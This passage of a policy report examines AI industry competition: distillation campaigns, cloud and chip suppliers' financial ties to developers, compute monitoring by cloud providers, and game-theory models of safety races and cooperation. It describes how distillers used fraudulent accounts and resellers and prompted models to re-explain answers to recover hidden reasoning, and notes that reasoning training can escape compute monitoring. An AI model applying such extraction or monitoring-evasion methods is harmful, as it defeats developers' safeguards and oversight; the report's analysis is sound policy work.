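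Open-weight models save even more work, because a company can start from one and pay only for further training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch concludes that a developer would find it hard to keep an advantage without improving its models. But Stanford HAI reports that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly disappearing the year before.

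### Distillation

A company can also distil a rival's model by sending it questions, discarding the poor answers and training another model on the rest. It pays for a difficult answer once and can use it many times. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B.

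Commercial campaigns are far larger. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say the companies opened false accounts, sent requests through resellers that removed identifying information, and asked models to explain answers they had already given, to recover reasoning that the developer had hidden. The agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They add that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained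 this way. If they are right, that figure is not a fair measure of what a newcomer needs to spend, since it excludes both the data and the development of the teacher model.

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, and accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to the scale and the deception. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

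It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Even when records of accounts and prompts prove that a company distilled a model, nobody can tell from them how good its own model would have been without distillation.

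Distillation also depends on continued access to the teacher model. The agencies advise American developers to detect suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they receive, which risks giving innocent customers worse answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If such measures work, distillation will become slower and more expensive, though answers a company has already collected will remain useful.

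### Catching up and reaching the frontier

Most of these forces help a company reach a level that another company has already reached. The 16 developers that had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024 took up to 20 months. By then OpenAI's newest model would have beaten the original in about 71% of comparisons, so a company that had only just matched GPT-4 had a useful product but was still well behind OpenAI.

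*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, finds that the price of running frontier models has been rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls. Newer models are larger and do more reasoning for each answer. A new company can therefore save money by waiting to match an existing level of performance, but waiting keeps it behind the frontier.

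Reuters reports that distillation also cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

The difference between following and leading affects how long a safety standard works. A government that regulates only the few companies at the frontier can cover nearly all the most capable models at any given time, but within about a year, many other companies may be able to offer the same abilities.

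### Can a safety reputation help newcomers?

A dangerous failure does more damage to a famous, established developer than to an unknown newcomer, which could make it easier for new companies to enter the market. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this effect.

The model has two companies, an incumbent already in the market and an entrant. Each trains a simple statistical predictor on a set of examples. For each example, the best answer for performance can differ from the best answer for safety, as when a user asks for dangerous information. A company chooses what share of its examples to label with each kind of answer. It suffers reputational damage if its predictor differs from the safe answers by more than a set limit, which is stricter for the incumbent than for the entrant. Each company seeks the best performance it can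 achieve within its limit.

Jagadeesan and colleagues then calculate how many examples the entrant needs to perform at least as well as the incumbent. In the simplest case, the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit at all. One might expect entry to be impossible. But the incumbent's safe answers pull its predictor away from the best performance, and leave an error, G, that more data cannot remove. The entrant trains for performance alone, so its error keeps shrinking as its number of examples, N, grows. That error is roughly proportional to N^(−ν), where ν measures how quickly data improves performance. The entrant catches up when its error falls to G, which requires about

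N = G^(−1/ν)

examples, ignoring constant factors. This number is finite however much data the incumbent has. With ν = 0.34, a value that other researchers estimated for language models, halving G makes the entrant need almost eight times as much data. The entrant's advantage therefore shrinks quickly if the incumbent finds a way to be safe without losing much performance.

When the incumbent has a limited amount of data, the amount the entrant needs depends on the size of the incumbent's dataset. If it is small, the safety limit hardly matters and the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. If it is larger, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the entrant's requirement only 5.6-fold. Beyond a certain size, adding to the incumbent's data no longer changes how much the entrant needs.

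The entrant's advantage also depends on the gap between the two safety limits. When Jagadeesan and colleagues give the entrant its own limit, halving the gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 at first, and by about 15 when the limits are closer together. A law that held every developer to the same standard would remove the advantage.

Several of the model's assumptions favour the entrant. Data is the only scarce input, so the entrant does not need to buy chips, hire researchers or persuade investors. It enters as soon as its performance matches the incumbent's, whereas real customers often stay with a supplier they know. The model also assumes that safety and performance conflict. They sometimes do, but a bank that lets an AI agent read its email would consider it poor performance if the agent followed malicious instructions.

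The assumption that large developers face stricter limits is more realistic. Some laws apply only to models trained with a great deal of compute, and millions of users will find faults that a small company's customers might miss. The model may therefore describe a real effect, though probably a weak one compared with the cost of compute. Increasing competition this way is also troubling, because the entrant succeeds by being less safe than the company it challenges.

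## What power do cloud and chip companies have over developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their compute from companies that also invest in them, resell their models or build competing ones. These suppliers could make safety a condition of access to chips and data centres. But they earn more when developers grow faster, which gives them a reason not to enforce that condition strictly.

### Who owns and owes what

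The table shows the largest ties between cloud providers and the two developers. The figures for the stakes come from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on a Microsoft filing, and from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The figures for Anthropic's commitments are the minimums in its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

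| Provider and developer | Provider's stake | Developer's spending commitment | Provider's income from the developer's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | Reportedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, non-voting | At least $110 billion | A fee on sales through its cloud |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7%, non-voting | At least $121.3 billion | A fee on sales through its cloud |
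| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | A fee on sales through its cloud |

None of these partnerships is still exclusive. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute in October 2025. It kept the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API until April 2026, when it announced that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud. New OpenAI products still launch first on Microsoft's Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

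Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The licence includes the models' architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them, under terms announced in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It also covers any artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. A safety rule that bound only OpenAI could therefore leave Microsoft free to build products on the same models.

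The revenue share gives Microsoft an interest in OpenAI's sales everywhere. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the arrangement had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Neither company has confirmed the 20% figure. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts the cap on total payments at $38 billion. At OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, a 20% share would be $10 billion a year, so OpenAI would reach the cap in just under four years, or sooner if its sales grow.

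Amazon and Google have little formal say in how Anthropic is run. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has no board seat or board observer. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors.

The two providers have more influence as suppliers and resellers. They kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales through their clouds in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. It also said that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", Hindustan Times reports.

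### Chip companies, and Google's several roles

Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, directly or through cloud providers, and increasingly invests in these developers. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI had a deal with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws. OpenAI had also agreed to use 6 gigawatts from Nvidia's competitor AMD and to spend $300 billion with Oracle over five years.

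Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied its IPO, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's owners now include companies at nearly every stage of making and renting out AI chips. When chips are scarce, a company such as Nvidia can decide which developer gets them first.

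Google depends less on outside suppliers than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It trains Gemini on its own tensor processing units (TPUs) in its own data centres. It also rents TPUs to Anthropic, so it earns money from Claude even when Claude takes customers from Gemini. Google still relies on Broadcom to help design the TPUs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), and on TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC also makes Nvidia's leading chips and, according to Anthropic, has at times been unable to meet demand.

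The wider cloud market is also concentrated. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, while Google had 5–10%. Google's cloud business is growing quickly. Its revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $33.2 billion for Azure, though Google's figure includes office software subscriptions.

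### How the money goes round

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a developer, which then spends the money on that supplier's products. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes an example from November 2025, when Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services.

If Microsoft pays the full $5 billion and Anthropic spends it all on Azure, Microsoft gets its cash back and reports $5 billion of sales. It has to pay to run the data centres, but it still owns the shares, which its accounts record as an asset. If Anthropic's value rises, Microsoft can report a further gain. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in a single quarter.

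The other $25 billion of Anthropic's commitment has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. Circular deals can make demand for compute look stronger than it is, but they cannot pay for most of that compute.

Some suppliers release their money in stages. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each depending on how much computing capacity Anthropic has in place. Google can attach revenue targets to as much as $30 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

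An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that rent in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

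These arrangements make slowing down expensive. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month. An earlier draft of the prospectus showed that roughly 80% of Anthropic's obligations either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. One exception is its deal for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, the parent company of its rival xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

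The contracts make caution more expensive, but they don't prevent it. A developer can pause training and use its computers to serve customers instead. Anthropic disclosed a month-long training pause in its prospectus, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August 2026 despite its own commitments.

Suppliers depend on the developers too. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and roughly equal to OpenAI's own revenue that quarter. If $2 billion of what Microsoft received was its share of OpenAI's revenue, the remaining $8 billion would equal about a quarter of Azure's revenue. Microsoft could do OpenAI great harm by cutting it off, but Microsoft would lose a lot of revenue.

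### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. A year later FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. The staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

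*FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) reports that FTC staff found the deals gave cloud providers "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over developers, to varying degrees. According to Tech Monitor, the staff were mainly concerned that the partnerships could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain, that contractual and technical obstacles could make it difficult for a developer to change provider, and that a provider could learn sensitive technical and business information about a company it competes with.

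The FTC published the report three days before President Trump took office. In August 2025, *Cloud and Competition Policy*, an analysis by the American law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance as uncertain.

The companies have since loosened some of the ties themselves. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, and Anthropic has added Microsoft to its suppliers. Switching is still a concern, however, because very large minimum payments can bind a customer almost as firmly as an exclusivity clause. A developer that has promised Amazon $110 billion must pay Amazon even if it signs with another provider.

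Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several partnerships under merger law, which applies only if one company gains enough influence over another and the businesses meet certain size tests. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size tests and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved from influence to control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

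The CMA never ruled on whether the Amazon, Google and OpenAI partnerships harmed competition. Its findings on Anthropic are also based on much smaller investments than the company has since received. Google has now put about $23 billion into Anthropic, more than the FTC counted for all three partnerships together.

### Using suppliers to enforce a standard

A cloud provider can refuse to rent out compute. It knows how many chips each customer has reserved and for how long, so it would notice a very large training run. If it also resells AI models, it can stop offering one that fails a test.

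Cloud companies may find it easiest to start setting safety standards with the models they resell. Microsoft offers its cloud customers more than 11,000 models, and its programming assistant GitHub Copilot includes models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. If Microsoft required all these models to pass the same security test, the requirement would affect developers in several countries without any new law. A developer that refused could still sell directly to customers, though it would lose some business.

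In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should take on a more formal role as intermediaries between governments and developers, much as banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

A provider would first establish who the customer is, then what kind of computing the customer is doing. In a large training run, the chips stay busy throughout and exchange large amounts of data. Serving users needs smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. The provider can often tell the two apart from network traffic and power use, without looking at the customer's data or code.

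Finally, the provider would estimate how much compute the customer has used:

compute = number of chips × maximum speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold in California's law on frontier models. If the developer did not report the run, a regulator could discover it from the cloud provider's records and order the provider to suspend service.

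Records of computing use are attractive mainly because they do not come from the developer. But they show only the size and timing of a training run. They can reveal that a company trained a large model without telling anyone, but not whether it tested the model properly or whether the model can break into a computer network.

### Where the proposal runs into trouble

Privacy is one difficulty, because customers need to trust that a cloud provider will not inspect their work. Heim and colleagues want to rely mostly on information that providers already hold, but even the size and date of a training run are valuable secrets. Someone at Google who knew when Anthropic had started a huge run could guess when Anthropic would release its next model, so a provider would need to keep such records away from its own AI teams.

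Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A provider that owns part of a developer and receives billions of dollars from it has good reason to overlook a breach. A provider that builds competing models has a motive to be too strict, or to pass off a commercial decision as a safety measure. The same company can have both motives. A regulator could reduce the problem by deciding for itself when a developer has broken a rule, so that the provider only reports usage and carries out orders.

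Some developers have no outside cloud provider to report on them. Google trains models in its own data centres, and SpaceX owns both xAI and the Colossus 2 data centre. A rule about renting compute would burden their competitors but not apply to them. The law could instead apply to every operator of a large data centre, but these companies would then report on themselves, and inspectors would have to check the reports.

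Using several suppliers gives a developer more bargaining power but also makes it harder to monitor, so competition policy and safety policy conflict here. Anthropic, for example, uses compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and leases chips from Broadcom, so no single supplier sees all of its work. Regulators would have to combine records from all of these companies to know how much compute went into one model.

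Cloud providers might miss some newer kinds of training if they look only for the traditional pattern of a training run. Much of the compute used to teach a model to reason goes into generating and scoring answers, which can look like ordinary use by customers.

### Which suppliers have safety duties

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all published frontier safety frameworks. Each framework covers the models that the company itself builds and does not commit it to supervising what other developers train on its chips. Nvidia also signed the White House Accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Frontier developers also depend on Oracle, Broadcom and TSMC, none of which is among the twelve companies with published frameworks.

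American governments have twice tried to give cloud companies legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make them report large training runs by foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later.

California's legislature went further in 2024 when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, assess whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to promptly shut down the computers that customer was renting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, places its safety duties on developers and does not require cloud providers to monitor them.

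## Does having few developers make common safety standards easier to keep?

Where no law or supplier enforces a safety standard, developers will keep to it only if each expects to lose by breaking it. In theory, this condition is easier to meet when there are few developers, but how quickly they can catch one another cheating matters about as much.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a game-theory paper on dangerous technology races.

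Developers deciding whether to keep a common safety standard face what economists call a collective-action problem. Suppose two developers each plan to spend three months testing their next model. If one skips the tests, it releases first and takes customers from the other. If both skip them, neither gains a lead and both sell a riskier model. Each would rather both test than both skip, but each is tempted to skip.

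Competition can encourage some kinds of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations pays for the mistake, while a more reliable chatbot lowers its costs and helps it win customers from its rivals. The agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

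Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are not the developer's customers, so they cannot punish the developer by buying elsewhere.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 1 scores −0.4, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores −0.2.

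The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

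s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/n, or 50% with two teams and 80% with five. In a larger field each team wins less often, so it bears less of the risk that it adds.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five if each team knows only its own capability. These figures are the same if every team also knows the others' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

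The finding that more teams are worse has one exception. Extra teams can help if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These percentages are not forecasts. Real frontier development has not had a single winner, and the lead has changed a dozen times since GPT-4. But a developer that believes the next model will be decisive may act as if there will be only one winner.

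*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

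### What makes cooperation likelier

In both models, companies choose how careful to be without any agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would lead companies to cooperate. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

Suppose a developer earns 3 if it and its rival both keep a safety standard, 4 if it alone cheats, 0 if only the rival cheats, and 1 if both cheat. Cheating earns it one more whatever the rival does, so it has reason to cheat even if it trusts the rival to keep the standard. Now suppose that fines or lost customers reduce the reward for cheating alone from 4 to 2. If p is the probability that the rival keeps the standard, keeping it is worth 3p and cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the developer should keep the standard if p is above one half. If it would also earn 0.5 instead of 0 when only the rival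 cheats, that threshold falls to one third.

Askell and her co-authors identify five things that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, a smaller reward for a company that cheats when others cooperate, and a larger loss when everyone cheats. Regulation and liability change several of these at once. They think regulation and liability are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety.

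Close competition makes cooperation harder, since a small cut in safety work may be enough to take the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are in that position, with nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index. But developers compete again with every new model, and a company that expects its rivals to retaliate has more to lose by breaking a common standard.

### How quickly must developers catch a cheat?

Retaliation can begin only after the others discover the breach. A simple repeated game shows how long they can afford to take.

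Suppose n identical developers share a total profit of 1 a month, so that each earns 1/n while all comply. A developer that cheats takes the whole profit for k months, until the others catch it, and then earns nothing. Developers value next month's profit at d times this month's, where d is a little less than 1. The value of each choice is:

complying: (1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − d)

cheating: 1 + d + … + d^(k−1) = (1 − d^k) / (1 − d)

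Complying pays at least as well as cheating if

d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

The table gives the longest delay that satisfies this condition. A dollar of profit a year away is worth 69 cents today when d is 0.97 and 28 cents when d is 0.90.

| Number of developers | Longest delay if d = 0.97 | Longest delay if d = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 13.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
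| 8 | 4.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 47 | 0.7 months | 0.2 months |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep a common standard even if a breach took a year to discover, provided they were patient. To keep one, the 47 developers in the OECD's count would need to discover a breach within about three weeks, because each developer in a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

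How impatient developers are matters as much as how many there are. Three developers with d at 0.90 have less time to catch a cheat than six with d at 0.97. A developer that expects to lose its position within months, or that urgently needs revenue to pay for compute, may care little about profits a year away.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the delay in more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They consider two companies that choose how fast to advance their models while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower speed. When the better model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

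If the danger is low, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because each gains too much by racing. If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long they take to discover a breach. In between, they can sustain it only if they discover breaches quickly enough. Suppose safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. A company that secretly races for six months while its rival moves only as fast as safety research gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and keeps it even if the rival then starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten the time it takes to discover a breach.

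In a repeated game, a company that learns of a rival's breach can respond to it, and the prospect of a response discourages breaches. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information is dangerous, but teams in its model choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only take more risk.

Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can stop development permanently but are unsure whether their rival is rational or will never stop. With faster detection, each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, faster detection can therefore undo an agreement to stop immediately, and only still faster detection restores it.

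### What the simple game leaves out

Real developers have different shares of the profit, and a developer with share m complies when m is at least 1 − d^k. In the invented market with shares of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, and with d at 0.97, the largest developer would comply even if the others needed almost 17 months to catch a violation. The smallest would comply only if they could catch one within about three and a half months, so monitoring has to be good enough to meet that shorter limit.

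An experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and cost 1, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps at no immediate cost. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received 100. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same game, adds that each unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of a setback. Unsafe choices by actual developers also create risks for everyone else.

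The punishment in the simple game is also unrealistically harsh, because a developer that breaks a voluntary standard will probably keep many of its customers. If it still earned half its former profit, the longest delay with d at 0.97 would fall from 13 months to 7 for three developers, and from 6 months to 3 for six. On the other hand, cheating is less tempting than the table implies, because most business customers stay with their main supplier and few cheats could win the whole market.

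In the game, everyone also knows what counts as cheating. Askell and her co-authors point out that the line between keeping an agreement and breaking it may be unclear, and that a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to. When OpenAI replaced two of its tests for dangerous biological abilities, for example, a competitor could have interpreted the change as either better science or a looser standard. Developers that retaliate on suspicion may destroy an agreement over a misunderstanding, but waiting for proof gives a developer that really is cheating more time.

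The game also leaves out developers that never joined the agreement, which could take customers from those that comply. It counts only the developers' profits, so it leaves out harm to the public, which could be great even if every developer keeps the standard, if the standard is too weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They therefore also have less incentive to cover such harms in a common standard.

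### The same conditions help price cartels

A developer deciding whether to keep a common safety standard faces the same calculation as a seller deciding whether to charge an agreed price. A seller that undercuts the others takes their customers until they notice and retaliate. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, puts the number of competitors first in its list of factors that affect tacit collusion, which means keeping prices or profits high without an explicit agreement. In theory, collusion is easier with fewer firms, but some studies find more actual cartels in markets with more firms.

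Developers that can easily keep a safety standard may also find it easy to keep prices high. Monitoring could help them do both, because a developer that can see its rivals' training runs can also judge whether it needs to cut prices before their next releases.

Agreements on safety and agreements on prices differ in who benefits. Askell and her co-authors observe that a price war hurts companies but helps their customers, whereas a race to the bottom on safety can hurt both. Developers can also agree on safety and still compete on quality and price. Competition law has to deal with cases where the distinction is harder to draw, such as a common delay for safety, which also lets every developer sell its old model for longer.

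### Would still fewer developers be safer?

A single developer always satisfies the condition in the repeated game, because it has no rival to take customers from. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest encouraging teams to merge. In 2018 OpenAI similarly promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. Below their critical number of companies, giving each company more resources also reduces the risk, because it can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk. Adding a developer can also help if it is a government-backed project that puts safety before speed. Private competitors may respond by becoming more cautious.

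In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a single frontier AI project, a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot, receive more investment if that went well, and then bring in the remaining projects. Frontier training would take place at a few heavily guarded sites. Companies and governments would join because they need advanced chips, whose supply is concentrated. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment subject to nuclear export controls. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers could reach the frontier without enormous data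 centres.

The main objection to a single project is that whoever controlled it would have enormous power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note, the research organisation Forethought found the overall effect of centralising very unclear but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. A merger might also reduce racing less than it seems, because teams inside one project can compete with one another and Chinese developers would remain outside it. Separate companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, and governments can regulate them without merging them.

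Some designs are meant to limit that power. A government could allow only one closely monitored project to pre-train the most powerful models and forbid it to sell anything to the public. Private companies would refine and sell the resulting models. Forethought has since discussed an international project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. The project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and divide votes among its members.

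*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on thousands of specialised models instead of a few giant ones. "Judge" models would rate each for qualities such as accuracy and legality, and a "router" would send every request to a suitable model, so a legal question might go to one trained on recent case law. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

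A specialised model is easier to test because it handles fewer kinds of request. Using several judges can also reduce mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the judges learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

Thousands of developers could not police one another. With 1,000 equal developers and d at 0.97, they would have to detect cheating within a day. The company running the router could instead refuse to use any model that failed a test, but it would then hold much of the power that the plan is meant to disperse. The plan also would not stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and selling it directly.

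Faster checks can achieve some of what a merger would. Six equal developers can keep a standard if breaches are detected within 6 months, and merging them into three extends that limit to 13 months. If inspectors could instead catch any breach within a month, as many as 33 equal developers could keep a standard with d at 0.97, under the game's generous assumptions. The argument for merging is stronger when breaches are hard to detect, but outsiders would then also struggle to check a single merged project.

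## Can the leading developers regulate themselves?

Since 2023 the leading developers have made a series of safety promises that nobody could legally enforce. Most wrote the rules they had promised, and some have delayed or cancelled a model on safety grounds. They have also loosened rules that became inconvenient, and outsiders have had little power to stop them. Two newer schemes, the White House Accord and a planned Standards Authority, are meant to do better. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies have tried similar arrangements, and the results varied widely.

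### Company safety frameworks

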